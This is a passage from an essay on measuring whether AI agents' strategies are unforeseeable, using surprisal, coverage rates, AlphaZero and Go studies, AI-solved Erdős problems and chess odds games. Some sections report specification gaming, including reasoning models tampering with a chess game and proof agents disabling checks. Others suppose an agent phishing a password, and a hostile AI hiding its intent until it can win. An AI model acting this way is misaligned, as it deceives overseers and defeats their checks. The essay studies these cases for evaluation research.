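The surprisal of such a move is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The probability is clearly a round number, but any figure between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 20,000 would give a surprisal within one bit of that. To calculate the excess over the expected surprisal, we would need the probabilities of all the other moves. However, a Go board has only 361 points, so the expected surprisal can't have been more than about 8.5 bits, its value if every point were equally likely. The excess was therefore at least 4.8 bits, and probably far more, since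 people usually favour a few moves in any position.

The probability came from AlphaGo's policy network. The network had learned from expert games how likely people were to play each legal move, so the probability describes the typical player in those games. Nobody asked Lee or the commentators for their own probabilities before the move, which might have been higher or lower.

*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) explains how AlphaGo could play a move that its own network rated so unlikely. The program's search combined the network's probabilities that a human would play each move with estimates of who would win, and the more often it examined a move, the less the probabilities counted. Move 37 must have had a very high estimated value, which AlphaGo had learned by playing against itself. But chance also affected which moves the search examined, so AlphaGo might have played something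 else if it had faced the same position again, and one game is only a sample of what an agent might do.

Lee won the fourth game with the help of his move 78, later nicknamed "God's Touch". Google DeepMind gives it the same 1 in 10,000 chance, so its surprisal is also 13.3 bits. The two moves were equally surprising even though Lee lost the match 4–1, so their surprisals alone don't show which player was stronger.

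We also don't know how rare these moves are. Suppose that in a typical position the network gives 100 legal moves a probability of 1 in 10,000 each. Together they have a probability of 1%, so if the network's forecasts are calibrated, a human game of 200 moves should contain about two of them. A useful test would check whether AlphaGo played more such moves than a human would have, which requires scoring every move of the match.

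### When nobody can list all the options

Outside board games, testers can't list every legal move, but they can ask experts to list the strategies they expect, with a probability for each. Suppose an AI agent will run an online shop for a month with $1,000, aiming to make as much profit as possible. The testers tell the experts the rules, the agent's resources and the time limit. Each expert then lists strategies and adds a class called "other" for everything the list leaves out. The testers seal the forecasts and start the agent. When it has finished, people who haven't seen the probabilities decide which class its strategy belongs to.

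One expert's forecast might look like this:

| Strategy | Probability | Surprisal if used (bits) | Excess surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercut rivals on price | 0.40 | 1.32 | −0.69 |
| Spend heavily on advertising | 0.30 | 1.74 | −0.27 |
| Buy and resell returned goods | 0.15 | 2.74 | +0.73 |
| Sell subscriptions | 0.05 | 4.32 | +2.31 |
| Other | 0.10 | 3.32 | +1.31 |

The expected surprisal is 2.01 bits. The agent buys up the last stock of a discontinued spare part and becomes its only seller. The expert had not thought of this strategy, so it counts as "other". Its surprisal is 3.32 bits, an excess of 1.31 bits over the expected value.

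The testers can't conclude much from this one result, because the expert gave a 1 in 10 chance of something unlisted, and events with that probability are common. If the forecast is calibrated, the excess has a standard deviation of about 0.85 bits, so 1.31 bits is only one and a half standard deviations above zero. But if the testers made 100 independent runs with forecasts like this one and the excess averaged 0.3 bits, the total would be three and a half standard deviations above zero by Spiegelhalter's method, which would rarely happen by chance.

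The runs have to be independent, though. If the agent discovers the spare-parts trick once and repeats it 99 times, the testers have learned about only one trick. Regan has to correct for a similar problem in chess, where a player's decisions in a game depend on one another.

The testers should also forbid probabilities of zero, because a single infinite surprisal would make the average useless. A minimum of 1% limits the surprisal of any one run to 6.6 bits.

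Excess surprisal can be near zero even when the experts foresaw little. Suppose they have no idea what the agent will do and give each of ten strategies a 10% probability. The surprisal and expected surprisal are then both 3.32 bits whichever strategy the agent uses, so the excess is always zero. Errors can also cancel. If an expert gives two strategies 45% each and the agent uses one 60% of the time and the other 30%, the average excess is still zero.

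Experts who know they have no idea what is coming are in something like the state that Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty. People who believe the claim therefore don't have to predict a positive excess. They would more naturally predict that even calibrated experts will have a higher surprisal when the skill gap is larger. A positive average excess would also show that the experts were overconfident. Defenders who wrongly think they know what is coming may be in more danger than those who admit they don't.

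### Coverage rate

Surprisal can be misleading when forecasters can use an "other" class. An expert who gives "other" a probability of 0.95 will score only 0.07 bits each time the agent does something unlisted, despite having named almost nothing that it did. The table shows the opposite problem, since selling subscriptions would have been more surprising than "other" even though the expert had thought of it. This difference matters because defenders can prepare for an unlikely strategy that is on their list.

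The coverage rate closes this loophole because a strategy counts as covered if the experts had listed it, whatever probability they gave it. If an agent used 50 different strategies and the experts had listed 34 of them, the coverage rate is 68%. With only 50 strategies, the margin of error spans about 55% to 81%, so testers need large samples to tell a falling rate from noise.

Testers also have to agree on whether to count runs or strategies. Suppose an agent uses the same listed trick in 40 of 50 runs and a different unlisted trick in each of the other ten. The experts anticipated 80% of the runs but only one of the 11 strategies, or 9%. The definition requires the share of strategies, but a defender who faces the agent once would also want to know the share of runs.

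The length of the list matters too, because someone who writes down a thousand ideas will cover almost anything. Testers could limit each expert to 20 strategies, or report the rates for the first five and the first 20. Panels do better than individuals. If ten experts each independently listed 30% of the strategies, their combined list would cover about 97%. Real experts think alike, so a real panel would cover less, but one expert's failure to foresee a strategy is still weak evidence that a large group couldn't foresee it.

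### Showing experts the plan

A low coverage rate shows that experts didn't think of a strategy, but strong uncontainability requires that they would fail to understand it even if they saw it. To check this, testers need a recognition test, in which they show experts the agent's plan before anyone knows the result, or at least before the experts do, and ask how likely it is to work.

The test needs some plans that failed, because otherwise an expert who predicts that every plan will work would get a perfect score. Suppose 20 plans worked and 20 failed, which makes 400 pairs of one success and one failure. The testers count the pairs in which the expert gave the success the higher probability. Guessing would get about 200 of them right, or 50%. A score of 80% would mean that the expert can usually tell good plans from bad ones, though a few good plans may still look hopeless.

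Suppose experts listed 30 of an agent's 50 winning strategies in advance. When they see the other 20, they rate 16 as likely to work and dismiss four. They might have thought of the 16 with more time, more people or another AI's suggestions. Only the four are evidence for strong uncontainability, and even that evidence is weak until the testers have run those plans several times, because an expert who gives a plan a 20% chance isn't wrong if it works once.

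Testers could show experts each plan twice, first alone and then with the agent's reasons for it, since an explanation might have been enough for Yudkowsky's medieval householder. If the reasons change the experts' judgment, recording which fact or argument they had lacked would help to separate an advantage in knowledge from one in reasoning. The failed plans need equally polished explanations, or the test will measure how well the agent argues.

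As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that scores language-model agents this way, with probabilities from experts beforehand and a recognition test afterwards. The gap is surprising because testers can restart such an agent from the same position hundreds of times, which nobody could do with the match in Seoul. The nearest evidence comes from chess and Go, and mostly concerns whether people can learn a machine's ideas after seeing them.

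### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They started with positions in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They compared the line of play chosen by AlphaZero's search with lines it rejected, and treated any pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the chosen line as a candidate concept.

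The next two steps removed more than 98% of the candidate concepts. The researchers first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept only those that helped it find the stronger version's moves in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for those concepts at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

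The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all rated above 2600. They first tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. Three of them had 12 puzzles in each phase and one had 16. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Together, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing its analysis and in 24 of 52 new puzzles afterward.

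This result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last phase. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero chose it, so the scores measure agreement with the program. The most important limitation for the larger claim is that the researchers deliberately selected concepts that a weaker network could learn, so we can't infer from the results what proportion of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn.

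The players' comments are useful because they come close to a recognition test. In one opening position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, because that pawn's advance would weaken the opponent's king. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural square for the bishop and hadn't thought of this idea, but quickly recognized it after seeing the analysis and called the move "clever".

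Another grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance on the edge of the board, but rejected it because of a rook move in reply. In AlphaZero's analysis, that reply left the rook badly placed. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players in the last phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The study marked these answers wrong, but a coverage rate would count them as successes. The grandmasters were therefore better at listing AlphaZero's moves than their scores suggest.

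### How much of AlphaZero's chess was new?

The essay whose writer offers to bet their life savings on AlphaZero also argues that the program mostly confirmed human chess theory, and that it wins by doing familiar things better and more consistently. AlphaZero independently rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and it found no secret shortcut to victory. Experts can explain why most of its moves are reasonable candidates, and they can make sense of many of the exceptions after playing through a few variations. The essay lists few new lessons for players, who learned to push the pawn in front of the king's rook a little more often and to worry less about giving up pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces.

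If this is right, experts should have a high coverage rate for AlphaZero's plans and do well on a recognition test, even though they can't predict its exact moves. The essay offers expert opinion and examples instead of scores, so the rate is unknown. Schut and colleagues' study doesn't contradict the essay, since they were looking for exceptions. They also compared the network's internal activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on the same number from human games. In one important layer, the activity spanned 8,269 independent dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, a difference of about 5%. Counting dimensions is only a rough substitute for counting ideas, but the result is compatible with most of AlphaZero's ideas overlapping with human ones.

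Readers of the essay replied that Go looks different. One suggested comparing tic-tac-toe, chess and Go in that order, because the machine's advantage may become stranger as the game becomes more complex. Three games are too few to establish a trend, but good evidence shows that Go professionals had missed a lot.

### What Go professionals learned after AlphaGo

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For each move, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo preferred. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the chance of winning is 47% after the player's move and 50% after KataGo's,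 the player's move scores 97.

The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, even though their living gave them every reason to look for better ones. It rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. Players improved more in the few years after they saw how machines played than in the previous 66 years.

The researchers also found the first move in each game that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their database. After AlphaGo, players made these new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which left new moves 0.09 points behind.

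Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised what the programs showed them. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. So did moves 21 to 50, which come after almost every game has become unique, and replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the database and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copying them would no longer count as new. Novelty still rose. Memorisation therefore can't be the whole explanation, and players probably absorbed some of the reasoning behind the moves.

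This supports the believer on one point, because the best human players had overlooked good moves for decades. It also suggests that they could understand many of those moves soon after seeing them, which we would not expect if strong uncontainability were true. The evidence is indirect, though. No professional before 2016 listed the moves a superhuman program might play, so nobody knows the coverage rate. The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, and KataGo judged the quality of every move, so players may have gained some points just by adopting its style.

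### How the measurements go wrong

People who know how something turned out tend to believe they saw it coming, so an expert who says afterwards that the spare-parts trick was obvious should get credit only if it was on the sealed list. A defeated side tends to make the opposite error, because it would rather call the winning move unforeseeable than admit to ignoring a warning. Recognition tests have a similar problem when experts already know the answer. Chess players have studied AlphaZero's games for years, so a grandmaster who recognises one of its ideas today may be remembering it.

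A very detailed description can make any strategy look improbable. Suppose experts predict that an agent will trick an employee into revealing a password. The agent does so by telephone, on a Tuesday, while pretending to be from the payroll department. If the description includes the day of the week and the experts had no reason to prefer one day to another, the surprisal rises by 2.8 bits. The coverage rate may fall to zero, even though the experts were right about everything that mattered. Shin and colleagues' measure of novelty is also very detailed. By move 21, 99% of professional games are unique, but most of those games would not surprise a professional.

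Very broad descriptions have the opposite effect, since "the agent will deceive someone" covers too many plans to be useful. A sensible rule is to treat two plans as the same strategy if the same preparation would stop both. Under that rule, changing the day of an attack doesn't make it a different strategy, but using a stolen laptop instead of a telephone call does. Testers should write the rule down, with examples, before the first run.

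Poorly chosen experts can make any agent's strategies look unforeseeable. A panel of economists, for example, might miss tricks that every market trader knows. The best check is to have the same panel forecast what skilled people will do in the same task. If the panel lists 28% of the agent's strategies and only 30% of the human ones, the agent is hardly more surprising than a person, and the panel is bad at this sort of forecasting. If it lists 80% of the human strategies instead, the case that the agent's are unforeseeable is much stronger. Experts should also have a reason to try, such as a payment that depends on their accuracy.

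Move 37 became famous because it was strange. The match in Seoul contained roughly a thousand moves, and anyone who searches that many for the oddest one will find something remarkable, whoever is playing. The same is true of an AI agent that leaves behind thousands of pages of logs. Testers should score every run or, if that is too much work, draw a random sample before they read any of them. (Whether the odd moves were any good is a separate measurement.)

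## Telling a superior surprise from a mistake

A chess player who leaves a queen where the opponent can take it may have blundered, or may have seen a forced checkmate nine moves ahead. The move's surprisal is the same either way, because it depends only on how unlikely experts thought the move was. To tell the two apart, testers have to compare what happens afterwards with what the experts expected.

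### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. If you give a rook sacrifice a 1% chance, RandomBlue will make it one time in a hundred. The sacrifice is bad news for you if Deep Blue makes it, because Deep Blue chooses moves to win, but good news if RandomBlue makes it at random.

Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so if it sacrifices the rook, it rated the sacrifice above every other move, including the capture you expected. You had thought the sacrifice was poor, but it is probably much better than you thought. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, so if it sacrifices the rook, you still have good reason to think the move is bad. Arbital attributes this difference to your limited ability to calculate. If you could follow every line of play to the end, you would learn nothing new about the position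 from Deep Blue's choice.

There is a gap in this argument, because Deep Blue may also surprise you when the move you *expected* turns out to be bad. Suppose you expect it to capture a pawn. You think there is an 80% chance that the capture is sound, which would give Deep Blue an expected score of 0.9, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would cut the score to 0.1. A quiet retreat would give it 0.3 for certain. Deep Blue can see whether the flaw exists, so before it moves you forecast a score of

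0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

If Deep Blue retreats, you know the flaw exists, and your forecast drops to 0.3. The surprise is good news for you, even though Deep Blue made the best move. Arbital mentions that the expected move may be worth less than you thought, but holds that a very unexpected move mostly means the machine found something unexpectedly good. That seems reasonable for a player with many options, but less so for a strong player in trouble.

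### Turning the comparison into a number

Before each move, the experts give a probability for every option and a forecast of the agent's final score. After the move, the testers calculate its surprisal. When the game is over, they subtract the forecast from the actual score. Over many games, they can see whether this difference rises or falls as surprisal increases. A simple measure is the slope of the best-fitting straight line:

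b = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)dᵢ / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²

Here sᵢ is the surprisal of move *i*, s̄ is the average surprisal, and dᵢ is the actual score minus the forecast. The slope is positive if the agent does better, relative to the forecast, after its more surprising moves, as Deep Blue should, and negative if it does worse, like RandomBlue.

Suppose the testers pick one move from each of five games played by agent A and five played by agent B. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the surprisals and forecasts are the same for both agents.

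| Surprisal (bits) | Forecast score | A's score | A's difference | B's score | B's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |

Both agents scored 2½ points, as the experts forecast, so their totals don't distinguish them. The slope is 6/40 for A, or +0.15 points per bit, and −4/40 for B, or −0.10. A's unusual moves seem to have merits that the experts missed, while B's look like errors.

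Five games are too few to be sure. Randomly shuffling A's five differences among the five surprisals would produce a slope at least this steep one time in 15. With 100 games, if surprisals typically vary by 2 bits and scores typically miss the forecast by 0.45, the slope would have a standard error of about 0.02, small enough to detect a slope of 0.05. The testers should count each game once, however many of its moves they score, because all those moves share one result. They can also use excess surprisal, so that positions where every move is hard to predict don't distort the slope.

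The experts must forecast the score before they see the move. If they see the queen sacrifice and think about it for ten minutes, they may work out that it wins and forecast a score near 1. The difference then disappears, and no evidence remains that they had missed the idea.

One more forecast covers the case where the strong player is in trouble. The testers ask what score the experts would expect after each possible move if that move had been chosen at random. In the pawn example, this is 0.3 for the retreat and 0.74 for the capture. If the experts are calibrated, an agent that chose between the two at random would average these scores. Deep Blue would score 0.3 after a retreat but 0.9 after a capture, because it captures only when the capture is sound. It therefore matches or beats these forecasts, which shows that its choices reflect information the experts lack, even when the slope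 is negative.

### Why a perfect evaluator's score will not do

The seemingly simpler method of scoring each move by the change in a very strong engine's evaluation has a ceiling, which is clearest if the engine is perfect. Every chess position is won, drawn or lost, and the best move leaves that value unchanged. No move can turn a drawn position into a won one, since a position with a winning move was won already. A perfect engine would therefore give real mistakes a negative score and every best move a zero, whether it was an obvious recapture or a brilliant sacrifice. A flawless agent would score zero on every move, so its scores would show no relation between surprise and quality. The quality score that Shin and colleagues used for Go professionals has a similar ceiling, since a move that matches KataGo's choice scores 100 whether or not anybody expected it.

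A perfect evaluator could still replace the *result*. If the experts forecast a score of 0.4 before the sacrifice and the evaluator knows that the position is won, the difference is +0.6, and later mistakes by either player no longer matter. What the evaluator can't replace is the experts' forecast, because the statistic measures what they failed to see. (Even then, it would undervalue a trap that only a perfect opponent would avoid.)

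### Systems that surprise without being superior

Computer programs surprised their makers long before they could do much. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues, collects stories from researchers who evolve programs by random variation and selection. In one, programs competed at a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved program made moves enormously far away. Its opponents ran out of memory and crashed when they tried to enlarge their internal picture of the board, so it won by forfeit. The program understood nothing about memory, and selection had kept a random change that happened to win.

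Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of similar cases since 2018. She calls them specification gaming, meaning that a system satisfies its goal as written but not what its designers wanted. In one well-known entry, OpenAI's agent in a boat-racing game scored more points by circling and hitting the same targets than it would have by finishing the race.

These stories fit Yudkowsky's concession that an agent can be unpredictable while being less able than people overall. They are also a biased sample, so a slope calculated from them would be worthless. People pass on the tricks that worked or amused them, and nobody wrote down the thousands of odd programs that did nothing useful.

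Language-model agents game specifications too. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told several models to beat a chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some, including DeepSeek R1, often tampered with the game without any hint that they should.

The statistic counts a successful hack of this kind as a superior surprise if the experts forecast whether the computer would record a win, and as a failure if they forecast whether the model would win by legal moves. An enemy in a real conflict would not care about the rules, but a test of chess skill must count only legal wins. Testers can record both results, as long as they decide beforehand which one bears on the claim.

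### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty, because a proof is correct or incorrect whether or not anyone expected it. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose core program checks every step and either accepts or rejects the proof (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

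*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Most of them come from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 still unsolved. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access.

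GPT-6 Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the run, but doing so cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it.

The researchers guarded against specification gaming, such as an agent redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true or switching off the kernel's checks. They compared each submission with their own copy of the statement and replayed the whole proof on a separate, isolated system, so nobody has to trust the model's own account of what it proved.

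Choosing the problems in advance is just as important. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures, so the public doesn't know how many problems were tried. OpenAI had published ten results by Astra a month earlier. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many.

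Further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings brought Astra's total to five solved problems. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining problems. Computing for all the attempts cost over $220,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research institute that ran the tests, concluded that AI breakthroughs on such problems were "real but still fairly uncommon". That description was soon out of date. The institute's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them by a newer OpenAI model. The 17 include solutions from anyone, at any cost, so they are not directly comparable with the two from the fixed-budget run.

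None of this gives a slope, because nobody collected mathematicians' forecasts of the methods an AI would use. Without them, there are no surprisals to compare with the results. Bloom expected that a solution to any of these problems would very probably contain important new ideas, and mathematicians can now begin to check this.

### New methods, or known ones well combined?

One of Astra's proofs is simple enough to outline. The Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962 is about networks of points in which edges join some pairs. A tree is a connected network without loops. According to the conjecture, a network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree on *k* points, if *n* is at least *k*.

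Astra's proof considers every possible ordering of the *n* points and counts the edges from the first point to later ones. If the network has *m* edges, the total over all orderings is exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. A separate argument shows that if the network lacks some tree on *k* points, the total can't exceed (*k* − 2)*n*!. Put together, these give

*m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2.

So any network with more edges than that must contain the tree. Counting one thing in two ways is among the oldest techniques in this branch of mathematics, but people had missed what to count.

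Adamczewski and Bloom call this proof "surprisingly short and elegant", and they describe two of the other solutions as elementary. In one of those, Astra improved on a result that Erdős and Paul Turán published in 1934. Astra solved that problem four times, apparently by three different arguments, which suggests that mathematicians had overlooked several routes and that its success was not one lucky guess. But Bloom thinks it will take some time to understand how the proof of the hardest of the five problems relates to earlier work. He also warns that a small change to a known method may be enough to solve even a famous problem.

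The ten earlier results have had more scrutiny. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each as solving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing problem. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians complain that two of the most exciting results rely on recent ideas that OpenAI didn't properly credit. One improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit into a box with 1,000 or more dimensions. Its key argument first appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and Miller calls the failure to credit it properly research misconduct. The other answers an old question about groups, a basic structure in algebra, by combining ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and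 at the same time elementary". OpenAI replied that it was meeting the usual standards for human mathematicians and would make small updates to its paper.

In the cases that outsiders have examined most closely, the AI combined known methods well. Scientific American credits it with superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces, but not with a profound leap. This gives sceptics only partial support, because a strategy made entirely of familiar parts can still be one that nobody foresaw. Someone who knows 1,000 techniques can form about 166 million combinations of three, far more than any panel could list. The evidence does count against strong uncontainability, since Thom and Bloom could follow these arguments soon after seeing them.

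Testers who want to measure novelty will need human judges. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which 30 expert referees graded 39 AI submissions for correctness, novelty and accuracy of citations, without knowing who had produced them. To learn whether surprising approaches succeed more or less often than ordinary ones, testers would also need referees to rate how surprising the approaches were in *failed* attempts. If the surprising approaches failed more often, Astra would look more like RandomBlue with an excellent proof checker.

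### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, but OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

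The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. People had to check the rest by reading them.

Press accounts disagree about whether anyone had verified OpenAI's results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted confirmed the breakthroughs. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed the findings. The second account is more plausible, since nobody could have refereed hundreds of research papers in a few days. OpenAI says that a single agent produced nearly every paper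 from a single prompt, but it kept its prompts private, and the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until others could repeat the work.

The overlap with Bloom's 68 problems is the best independent evidence. He chose them before the release and without reference to what this model could do, so OpenAI could not have picked an easy set afterwards.

### Whose discovery was it?

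A surprising and correct answer may also be someone else's work. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's then vice president of science claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had instead found solutions that mathematicians had already published. A literature search can identify an earlier solution only if it was published.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a find by its AI model Claude, which it said had worked with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme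 and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the genes for a known enzyme and a mystery protein. Anthropic named the system ART. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that, by the company's own account, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and only the wider system was new.

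Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian account of the same article, Mestre says he first found these enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers on the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not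 trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

Both sides may be telling the truth, because two groups can find the same thing in public data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The dispute matters a great deal for credit and privacy but less for the claim about unforeseeable strategies. If Mestre's account of his own work is right, a human group made the finding first, whether or not Claude learned of it from his drafts. A panel of experts that included his group would have had the system on its list, while a panel without it might have recorded a high surprisal for something other researchers already knew. It is also too early to call the finding a success, since nobody yet knows what ART does.

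Mestre fears that the model picked out the repeats because his drafts had leaked into its training data. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training data ended before he uploaded them. If that model also picked out the repeats, leaked drafts could not be the reason. If it missed them, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model would also be weaker.

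## Measuring how large a disadvantage skill can overcome

Even a system whose surprising moves are usually good might be too short of money, computers or allies to win. Chess players have an old way of measuring how large a shortage skill can make up for. A much stronger player gives odds, which means starting without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Testers can find the break-even handicap for two players with a known skill gap by increasing the odds until each side scores half the points.

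The Elo formula needs only one extra term, H, which is the number of Elo points that the missing piece costs the stronger player. If D is again the rating difference, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(D − H)/400)).

This equals one half when H equals D, so a handicap is worth whatever skill gap it cancels.

The same piece is worth more to a good player than to a bad one. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, quotes rough estimates by the American grandmaster Larry Kaufman of who could give a knight to whom:

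| Stronger player's rating | Weaker player's rating | Value of the knight (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman estimates that an extra piece is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker side is an international master (the title below grandmaster), but perhaps 50 when it is an average eight-year-old. Weak players often lose a piece by mistake, so an extra one doesn't protect them for long. Testers therefore can't measure a handicap on novices and apply the result to experts.

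### An amateur against Stockfish

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. He thought the details of the fight hardly mattered, because the amateur couldn't expect to win. titotal replied that an amateur can win with enough extra pieces, and played Stockfish 14 to find out how many. titotal was rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3549, so the Elo formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million with equal pieces.

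titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen, and two of four when it played without two bishops. When Stockfish was missing a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win, a win rate of about 2%. The few games in which Stockfish was missing only a knight were hopeless for titotal.

titotal's method at queen odds was to avoid large blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. On the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, titotal began with 39 points against 30. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, that becomes 27 against 18, so a 30% advantage has grown to 50%. The position is also simpler, with fewer traps to fall into.

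The same count values a rook almost as highly as two bishops, but the results were very different. A rook usually stays in its corner until late in the game. Until titotal's extra rook came into play, Stockfish faced roughly equal forces, and it usually won back most of the difference in that time. A resource helps little while its owner can't use it, and the same would apply to an army that doesn't yet know it is at war.

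titotal concluded that some shortage of resources will always be too great, however intelligent the side that suffers from it. If people caught a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity and servers. A weaker AI that people controlled might then be able to defeat a smarter one that they didn't. titotal also admitted that the experiment can't tell us what advantage over a real AI would be equivalent to a queen.

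Readers of the post replied that an intelligent AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. Detecting deception is a contest of intelligence, so people might not learn of the conflict until they had lost it. These readers accepted the chess result but doubted that humanity would get to use its initial advantage. Another reader pointed out that strategy games often give the computer extra resources at the hardest settings, yet people can reliably beat it. That is fair evidence that the more skilled side, here the people, can overcome a shortage of resources.

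titotal broke even when Stockfish was missing two bishops, which implies the bishops are worth about 2,450 Elo points. By Kaufman's estimates, a knight is worth 200 or 300 points at titotal's level, and two bishops can't be worth ten times as much as a knight. The discrepancy could partly be because there were only four games and the Elo formula is unreliable for such large gaps, but most likely Stockfish was playing far below its usual strength.

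### Why perfect play is the wrong way to give odds

Stockfish looks for the best move against perfect replies. This works very well when the sides start equal. But when it starts without its queen, nearly every move loses against perfect replies, so its search does little to favor moves that a person would find difficult to answer.

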